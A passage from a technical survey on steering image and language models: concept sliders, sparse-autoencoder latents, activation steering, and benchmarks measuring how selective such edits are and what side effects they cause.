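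Sliders can also learn from pairs of images. Gandikota and colleagues varied single StyleGAN channels, including one for the distance between the eyes, and used the resulting images to train sliders for a diffusion model. This method can transfer control of a factor from a network with a disentangled coordinate for it to one with no known equivalent.

Later methods obtain the direction differently. *FreeSliders* (2025) needs no training and extends sliders to audio and video. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) runs a flow model with a similar adapter, once at positive and once at negative strength, and extracts from the two passes a single signed direction in the velocity. This direction turns the lights in a scene on or off. The method needs very little data but covers only this one operation.

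#### Sparse autoencoders in image models

Some researchers train sparse autoencoders on the text encoder, the network that turns the prompt into embeddings. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) does this for Stable Diffusion, changes selected latents, and passes the altered embeddings to the denoising network. *All-in-One Slider for Attribute Manipulation in Diffusion Models* (2025) trains one autoencoder on the text embeddings of a larger model, so that one set of latents controls many facial attributes instead of a separate slider for each. *SAEdit* (2025) edits the embeddings of individual tokens.

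*CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) edits embeddings at the narrowest layer of the denoising network, using an autoencoder with 65,536 latents. For each attribute, it trains a linear map from the latents to a change in the embedding that moves the image towards a text description, such as a smiling face. To make an edit, it keeps only the latent with the largest weight in this map and adds that latent's column of the map to the embedding, multiplied by the latent's value and a chosen strength. This column is not the autoencoder's dictionary vector, so the results are little evidence about whether dictionary vectors are good directions to add to an embedding.

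He and colleagues score edits with the editing precision ratio (EPR), the average change in the target's logit divided by the average change in the other attributes' logits. A ratio of 1 means the other attributes changed as much as the target on average. They compare CASL with Concept Sliders; Asyrp, which learns a change to the same layer without an autoencoder; and SwiftEdit, a one-step text-guided editor. The table also gives the ratio when the pipeline reconstructs the photograph without editing it, which still alters it slightly.

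| Attribute | Reconstruction only | Concept Sliders | Asyrp | SwiftEdit | CASL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.68 | 0.95 | 3.20 | 3.36 | 4.47 |
| Big nose | 0.21 | 1.04 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Young | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.69 | 1.54 | 1.82 |
| Beard | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.74 | 1.26 | 2.16 |
| Blond hair | 0.11 | 0.76 | 1.17 | 1.30 | 1.39 |

CASL has the highest ratio for every attribute, but each figure comes from only 32 photographs. Its spread for smiling is 2.32, about half the average. If the spreads are standard deviations across photographs, CASL's lead over the next-best method is clearly larger than the uncertainty only for smiling, where it is about two standard errors. CASL also preserved identity less well than Concept Sliders when making faces younger, with a face-similarity score of 0.39 against 0.65.

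Even the best method still changes much more than the target factor. When the target was a big nose, the other attributes changed on average 94% as much as the target did. The exact percentage means little, because this measure does not rescale the logits as AD does, so classifiers with a wider range of scores count for more. But a ratio near 1 does not indicate a selective edit on any reasonable scale.

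Editing more latents steadily lowered the ratio of target change to collateral change, making edits less precise. Using more latents did make attributes easier to read. A linear classifier recognised smiling with 67% accuracy from the top latent and 99% from the top 16. With one latent, target and collateral change both grew with the strength of the edit and their ratio stayed almost constant, so a weaker edit was no more selective.

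### Current evidence on selectivity

As of October 2026, StyleSpace provides the most direct evidence that single coordinates of a trained generator can control single visible attributes, covering 16 of 26 facial attributes in a generator that produces only portraits. Diffusion models generate a much wider range of images, but their edits mostly use directions trained for a chosen attribute rather than coordinates already in the model. Concept Sliders most clearly shows that extra training can reduce a known side effect.

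The published scores cannot be used to rank the two approaches because they come from different measures. AD fixes the change in the target and rescales the other changes, EPR divides raw changes, and interference is how often race or gender changes. A fair comparison would apply one measure to the same attributes at equal target strength, count the failed edits, and include attributes that are correlated in the training photographs.

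## Side effects of editing language models

Side effects are harder to isolate in text than in generated images, because a language model's output may diverge completely after the first changed word, even when the edit affects only the target property. Researchers therefore score the text, or the model's last embeddings, with classifiers or another language model, and many score only the target property. Mueller and colleagues scored four factors at once, on sentences whose factors they controlled, so they could compare how well a method recovers factors with how well it changes one without changing the others.

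### Sentences with four known factors

Mueller and colleagues wrote a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules that builds sentences by random choices, and generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences with it. Every sentence has a label for four factors:

- voice (active or passive);
- tense (present or past);
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative);
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other).

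"The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present-tense, positive and about science. By default, these factors vary independently. To imitate real text, some training sets include extra positive science sentences, so that those two values have a chosen correlation of up to 1. The two values stay uncorrelated in the test sentences, so a method that had confused them would score lower.

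Mueller and colleagues ran the sentences through two language models with fixed weights, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They used the resulting embeddings to train ReLU SAEs, TopK SAEs with 128 active latents, sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs), and SpADE, an SAE that activates latents according to the distance between the embedding and a learned vector. The SSAEs used embeddings from the last layer, and the others used embeddings from a middle layer. For comparison, they included public SAEs trained on ordinary text and 11 linear probes trained with labels, one for each factor value.

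### Good recovery scores

On the mean correlation coefficient, the probes beat every SAE until the correlation in the training data reached 0.9, usually by a wide margin. SSAEs and TopK SAEs did best among the methods without labels. The scores of the probes and SpADE held steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then fell, while those of the SSAEs stayed level up to 1. Mueller and colleagues say that the theory of SSAEs predicts this. But the theorem requires pairs of sentences in which one value changes without the other, and at a correlation of 1 there are no such pairs.

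In every type of SAE, the DCI scores were high for disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness but low for completeness. So most latents followed one factor, but each factor was spread over many latents. Probes limited to a few latents generally needed about ten before their accuracy levelled off. The high disentanglement score is weaker evidence than it looks, because adding extra coordinates raised it in the stress tests described earlier, even though those coordinates were mixtures.

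Based on these scores, Mueller and colleagues expected steering to be selective. They thought that if it failed, the edit would be too weak to change its target, because one latent holds only part of a factor.

### Low selectivity

For each factor value, they picked the latent whose activity correlated most strongly with it and set that latent to five times its highest value in the training data. They also added back the part of the embedding that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so that reconstruction errors could not affect the result. A second set of probes, trained on the model's last layer, measured how the logit of every factor value changed.

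Let Δᵢⱼ be the change in value j after steering the latent for value i. The selectivity of that latent is

|Δᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Δᵢⱼ|,

where the sum runs over the values of the other three factors. Independence reverses the roles and compares |Δᵢᵢ| with the total effect that the latents for other factors have on value i. For example, suppose that steering "positive" raises its own logit by 4, raises "past" by 1, lowers "present" by 1, raises "science" by 2 and changes nothing else. The selectivity is then 4/4 = 1. Neither ratio has an upper limit.

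The table gives the average over all factor values, for SAEs trained on weakly and strongly correlated sentences.

| SAE type | Correlation | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Gemma | Independence, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
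| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

The denominator sums seven to nine terms, so an edit that moved every value equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14. A selectivity of 0.84 means the target moved six to eight times as far as the average other value, and 0.29 means two to three times as far. All the edits therefore moved their target further than the average other value. But the average selectivity in every row is below 1, which means the other values together typically moved further than the target. Some individual latents scored higher, and the best, in an SSAE on Pythia, reached 1.29.

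Stronger correlation in the training data lowered the selectivity of TopK SAEs on Pythia from 0.84 to 0.53 but raised it on Gemma from 0.45 to 0.67. Since the averages come without a measure of spread, some of these differences may be noise.

The low scores of the ReLU SAEs and the SSAEs may have specific causes. About 45% of the ReLU SAE's latents were active on a typical Pythia input, and about half on Gemma, compared with 2.4% and 0.6% for TopK. Because the ReLU SAEs were hardly sparse, their scores are weak evidence about well-trained ones. The SSAEs learned from randomly paired sentences, which usually differ in several factors, and their guarantee does not cover factors that take only a few discrete values.

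The experiment shows that good recovery scores and poor selectivity can occur together, but not how often they do in practice. The grammar's sentences are much more uniform than ordinary text, and the experiment would miss side effects on anything other than the four factors. It measures effects with probes on the last layer, not in generated text. These probes were accurate on unedited sentences, but setting a latent to five times its maximum may produce embeddings unlike any they were trained on.

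The few printed samples show that edits change the generated text. Steering Gemma towards science turned a continuation of "Once upon a time" into a story about a girl with congenital heart disease. When the sparse autoencoder was trained on data in which science sentences were always positive, the story also described the girl as brave.

### Why effects that add up can still be unselective

Poor selectivity does not seem to come from latents interfering with each other inside the network. Mueller and colleagues steered two latents separately and then together, at strengths from 0.1 to 5. If the latents do not interact, the change from the joint edit should equal the sum of the two separate changes. The sums predicted the joint changes almost perfectly, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00 for every SAE type, model and correlation.

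For the SSAEs, additivity is nearly guaranteed. They edit the last layer, and the probes that measure the effect are linear functions of that layer, so the effects of two edits must add if both use the same embedding. For the other SAEs, the edit passes through half of the network before the probes measure its effect, so additivity is an empirical finding.

Two edits are additive if their combined effect is the sum of their separate effects, and an edit is selective if it changes only its target factor. In the running example, adding the reading direction u = (1, −0.75) raises sentiment by 1.56 and lowers tense by 0.94, while adding v = (0, 1.25) raises tense by 1.56 and lowers sentiment by 0.94. Adding both raises each factor by 0.62, which is the sum of the separate effects, so the edits are additive even though neither is selective.

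Additive side effects are easy to correct once measured. In the example, u + 0.6v equals (1, 0), the writing direction for sentiment, so adding 0.6 times the second edit cancels the side effect of the first. This correction requires measuring every factor that matters, and the study did not try it. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), which treats steering as an alternative to retraining a model, lists combining edits reliably as an open problem.

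### Prompting, fine-tuning and simple vectors

A user can also get a model to write about a topic by asking it to. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with prompting and with fine-tuning (further training on examples). For each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, they took 500 concepts from automatic descriptions of SAE latents and generated 144 training examples per concept.

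For steering, another language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it still followed the user's instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the overall score 0, so an edit that inserts the concept but ruins the answer scores 0. Each steering method used the strength that had worked best on a separate set of instructions. The benchmark also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text, using the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance.

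| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuned edit of the embeddings) | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (Gemma-2-2B only) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA (fine-tuned low-rank change to the weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
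| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe, a reading direction, detects concepts as well as any method but steers worse than nearly all of them. The difference of means, which approximates a writing direction, detects concepts equally well and steers more than twice as well as the probe. Using labels to choose an SAE latent greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering.

These averages compare methods, but within one method, detection can still predict which concepts will steer well. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* reports that simple measures of the separation between a concept's positive and negative examples correlate strongly with how well its steering vector works, even after controlling for layer and data set. In an artificial experiment with superposition, the same measures also tracked how close the estimated direction was to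 the true one. These results concern the strength of an edit, and a strong edit may still change other factors.

AxBench measures two kinds of damage, lost fluency and ignored instructions. Wu and colleagues found that increasing the steering strength always lowered the instruction rating, for every method. But the benchmark doesn't test whether steering also shifts unrelated concepts. If steering a model towards the concept of bridges also made every answer more formal, the score could stay the same.

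SAEs may have done poorly partly because of how their latents were described. The researchers acknowledge that automatic descriptions tend to pick out single words and miss broader meanings. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) repeats the ratings on Gemma-2-9B with labels from Stack Exchange forums and argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

### Latents that detect and latents that control

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) give another reason for the weak result: the latent that responds to a concept is usually not the one that makes the model write about it. They computed two scores for each latent, both based on the 20 tokens that the latent's dictionary vector would promote most if it acted directly on the model's output.

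- The input score is the share of the tokens on which the latent is most active that also appear in this list.
- The output score comes from one edited run on the neutral prompt "In my experience,". It is the increase in the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list, weighted by that token's rank.

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores were high and output scores were near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Both scores were low in the layers in between. Few latents scored high on both.

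Two latents illustrate the difference between a high input score and a high output score. One, at layer 8, activates on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Steering it had little effect at moderate strengths and made the model repeat "school" at high strength, as if the previous word had been "primary". The other, at layer 22, promotes "hair" and has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering it at a suitable strength made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

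The rare latents that score high on both counts have a different side effect. Steering a latent for "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly. The model seems to respond as if "contact" had just appeared in the text, so it produces whatever usually follows that word.

To test whether the output score helps with steering, Arad and colleagues removed latents with low scores and counted how often the listed tokens appeared in the generated text. The average rose from 0.5–0.6 per text to 1.1–1.4, and removing latents at random did not help. This test is partly circular, since the score and the count use the same list of tokens. AxBench provides a more independent check, because another model judges whether the text contains the concept:

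| Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, all latents, run by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as reported in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, as reported in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper's abstract reports a two- to threefold improvement, which is correct relative to the scores published in AxBench. Relative to the paper's own unfiltered run, filtering improves the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The rest of the gain comes from rerunning the benchmark, perhaps because the instructions differed. Filtering out a latent also removes its concept from the average, so the filtered score seems to cover fewer concepts than the scores for ReFT-r1 and prompting. Filtering identifies which latents can steer the model, but it doesn't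 provide a way to steer toward a concept whose latent fails the test.

Later work also finds that a latent's activity is a poor guide to how well it controls the model's output. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) selected latents by how far they moved a model's responses towards safe ones. Of the top ten, four were most active on text about safety, and the other six seemed to affect the surrounding conversation. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer. Latents that point in nearly the same direction as a probe steer about equally well, which fits the low completeness in the grammar experiment, where each factor was spread over several latents.

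When Mueller and colleagues repeated their grammar experiment with latents chosen by estimated effect on the target probe, the edits became much stronger, but selectivity and independence fell slightly. They suggest that this rule selects latents with a large effect on the target without excluding those that also affect other factors.

### Scores that penalise collateral change

An earlier benchmark did include side effects in its score. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, used entities with several known attributes, such as cities with a country, a continent, a language and a time zone. To test a candidate feature for "continent", they run the model on a prompt about Paris, replace the feature's value with the one from a prompt about Tokyo, and look at two kinds of question:

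1. The Cause score is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes as intended, so that the model now puts Paris in Asia.
2. The Iso score is the share of cases in which the other attributes stay the same, so that people in Paris still speak French.

The Disentangle score is the average of the Cause and Iso scores. Doing nothing gives a Cause score of 0 and an Iso score of 1. Copying every attribute of Tokyo to another city gives a Cause score of 1 and an Iso score of 0, if the two cities differ in every attribute. Both useless edits score 0.5, so only scores above 0.5 are informative.

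On Llama2-7B, the best method was a version of distributed alignment search trained directly for selectivity, that is, to change the target attribute while keeping the others the same. It needs labels for the attributes that should not change.

A perfect score may be impossible for some attributes. A city's country determines its continent, so if an edit moves Paris to Japan but keeps it in Europe, the result matches no real city. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not store two attributes separately, and they treat a failure to separate them as information about the model.

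*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a broader benchmark with four tasks: completing a sentence with the right name, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. Its test for single variables also swaps values between inputs, and an edit succeeds if the model gives the answer that a stated hypothesis predicts. For instance, a second prompt may put the correct option in a different position and use different letters. An edit that copies only the position from the second prompt should make the model answer with the original prompt's letter for that position. If the edit also copies the letter, the answer is wrong, which lowers the score, but a change in tone would not affect it.

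Distributed alignment search again did best on MIB, and SAE latents did no better than the raw coordinates of the embedding. The top of the ranking changed in a later competition on the same benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from methods that used nonlinear functions in training, so a rotation of the axes is not the best available description of these variables.

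A single direction may cover only part of a factor that has many values. *MAxBench* (2026) scores a representation on whether it captures only the target concept (exclusivity) and whether it captures all of that concept (completeness). It compares ten methods on six concepts and four models.

### Side effects across 67 behaviours

RAVEL and MIB test a few attributes, but users of a chat model care about many behaviours. *SteeringSafety* (2025) measures how steering one safety-related behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, affects results in nine areas, including hallucination and bias. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements so far, covering 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. These models are larger than those in the grammar experiment but far smaller than leading commercial systems.

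One study computed a steering vector for each of 67 behaviours as a difference of means, and kept the vectors that reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. This left 52 vectors for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen. Each model was then steered on 96 prompts, at five strengths that left the text intact, with four samples per strength. Another language model rated every response on all 67 behaviours from 1 to 4. The effect of one behaviour's vector on another behaviour is the slope of the second behaviour's rating against the steering strength.

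Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant effect, or 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths. Random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects come from the steering vectors and not from disturbing the model in general. Some vectors had far fewer side effects than others. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent affected nine.

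One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in these side effects: many vectors made responses either more elaborate or more terse, which changed initiative, depth of explanation and concision together. Some of this is unavoidable, because a response usually can't become more concise and more detailed at once. But similarity between the written descriptions of two behaviours barely predicted their effects on each other, and about half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged after the researchers removed the main pattern.

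#### Predicting side effects

A common safety check compares a new steering vector with existing ones by cosine similarity and assumes that dissimilar vectors do not affect each other's behaviours. Ong and colleagues found that cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several variants explained 23%. Similarity to the refusal vector predicted the effect on refusal poorly, so low similarity is no evidence that an edit is safe.

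Cosine similarity cannot predict side effects in general because it is symmetric and side effects are not. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where both effects were significant, 18–26% had opposite signs like this. In the running example, steering sentiment with a + 0.5b raises tense by 0.5, while steering tense with b − 0.5a lowers sentiment by 0.5.

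Ong and colleagues instead predict the effect of a vector vᵢ on behaviour j as

rⱼ · (W vᵢ),

where W is a linear map that estimates how a change at the edited layer appears a few layers later, and rⱼ is a probe for behaviour j at that later layer. The steering vector acts as the writing direction and the probe as the reading direction, so the prediction can differ in the two directions. Both W and the probes come from ordinary text, without any steering.

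For the side effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was less reliable across all side effects, where the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.79 to 0.91 between two halves of the measurements. How much each behaviour had changed under other edits was a better predictor of which behaviours would change most.

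A language model gave all the ratings. A second model from another family agreed closely (rank correlation 0.93), but human raters reproduced the ordering on only four of 15 selected behaviours. The side-effect count also depends on the list of behaviours, since splitting one behaviour into several related ones would raise it without changing the model.

#### Smaller edits

One can also try to reduce side effects rather than predict them. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) introduces COAST, which looks for the least disruptive edit that brings the embedding into a required alignment with the steering direction. It keeps the embedding's length fixed and estimates from the data which directions are disruptive to change.

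How well such a rule preserves other factors depends on how it penalizes edits. Suppose the penalty is small for movement along directions in which embeddings often vary. If sentiment and tense have a correlation of 0.5, the least-penalized edit that raises the sentiment reading by one unit is a + 0.5b, the same mixed direction that the covariance matrix gave earlier, so tense changes too.
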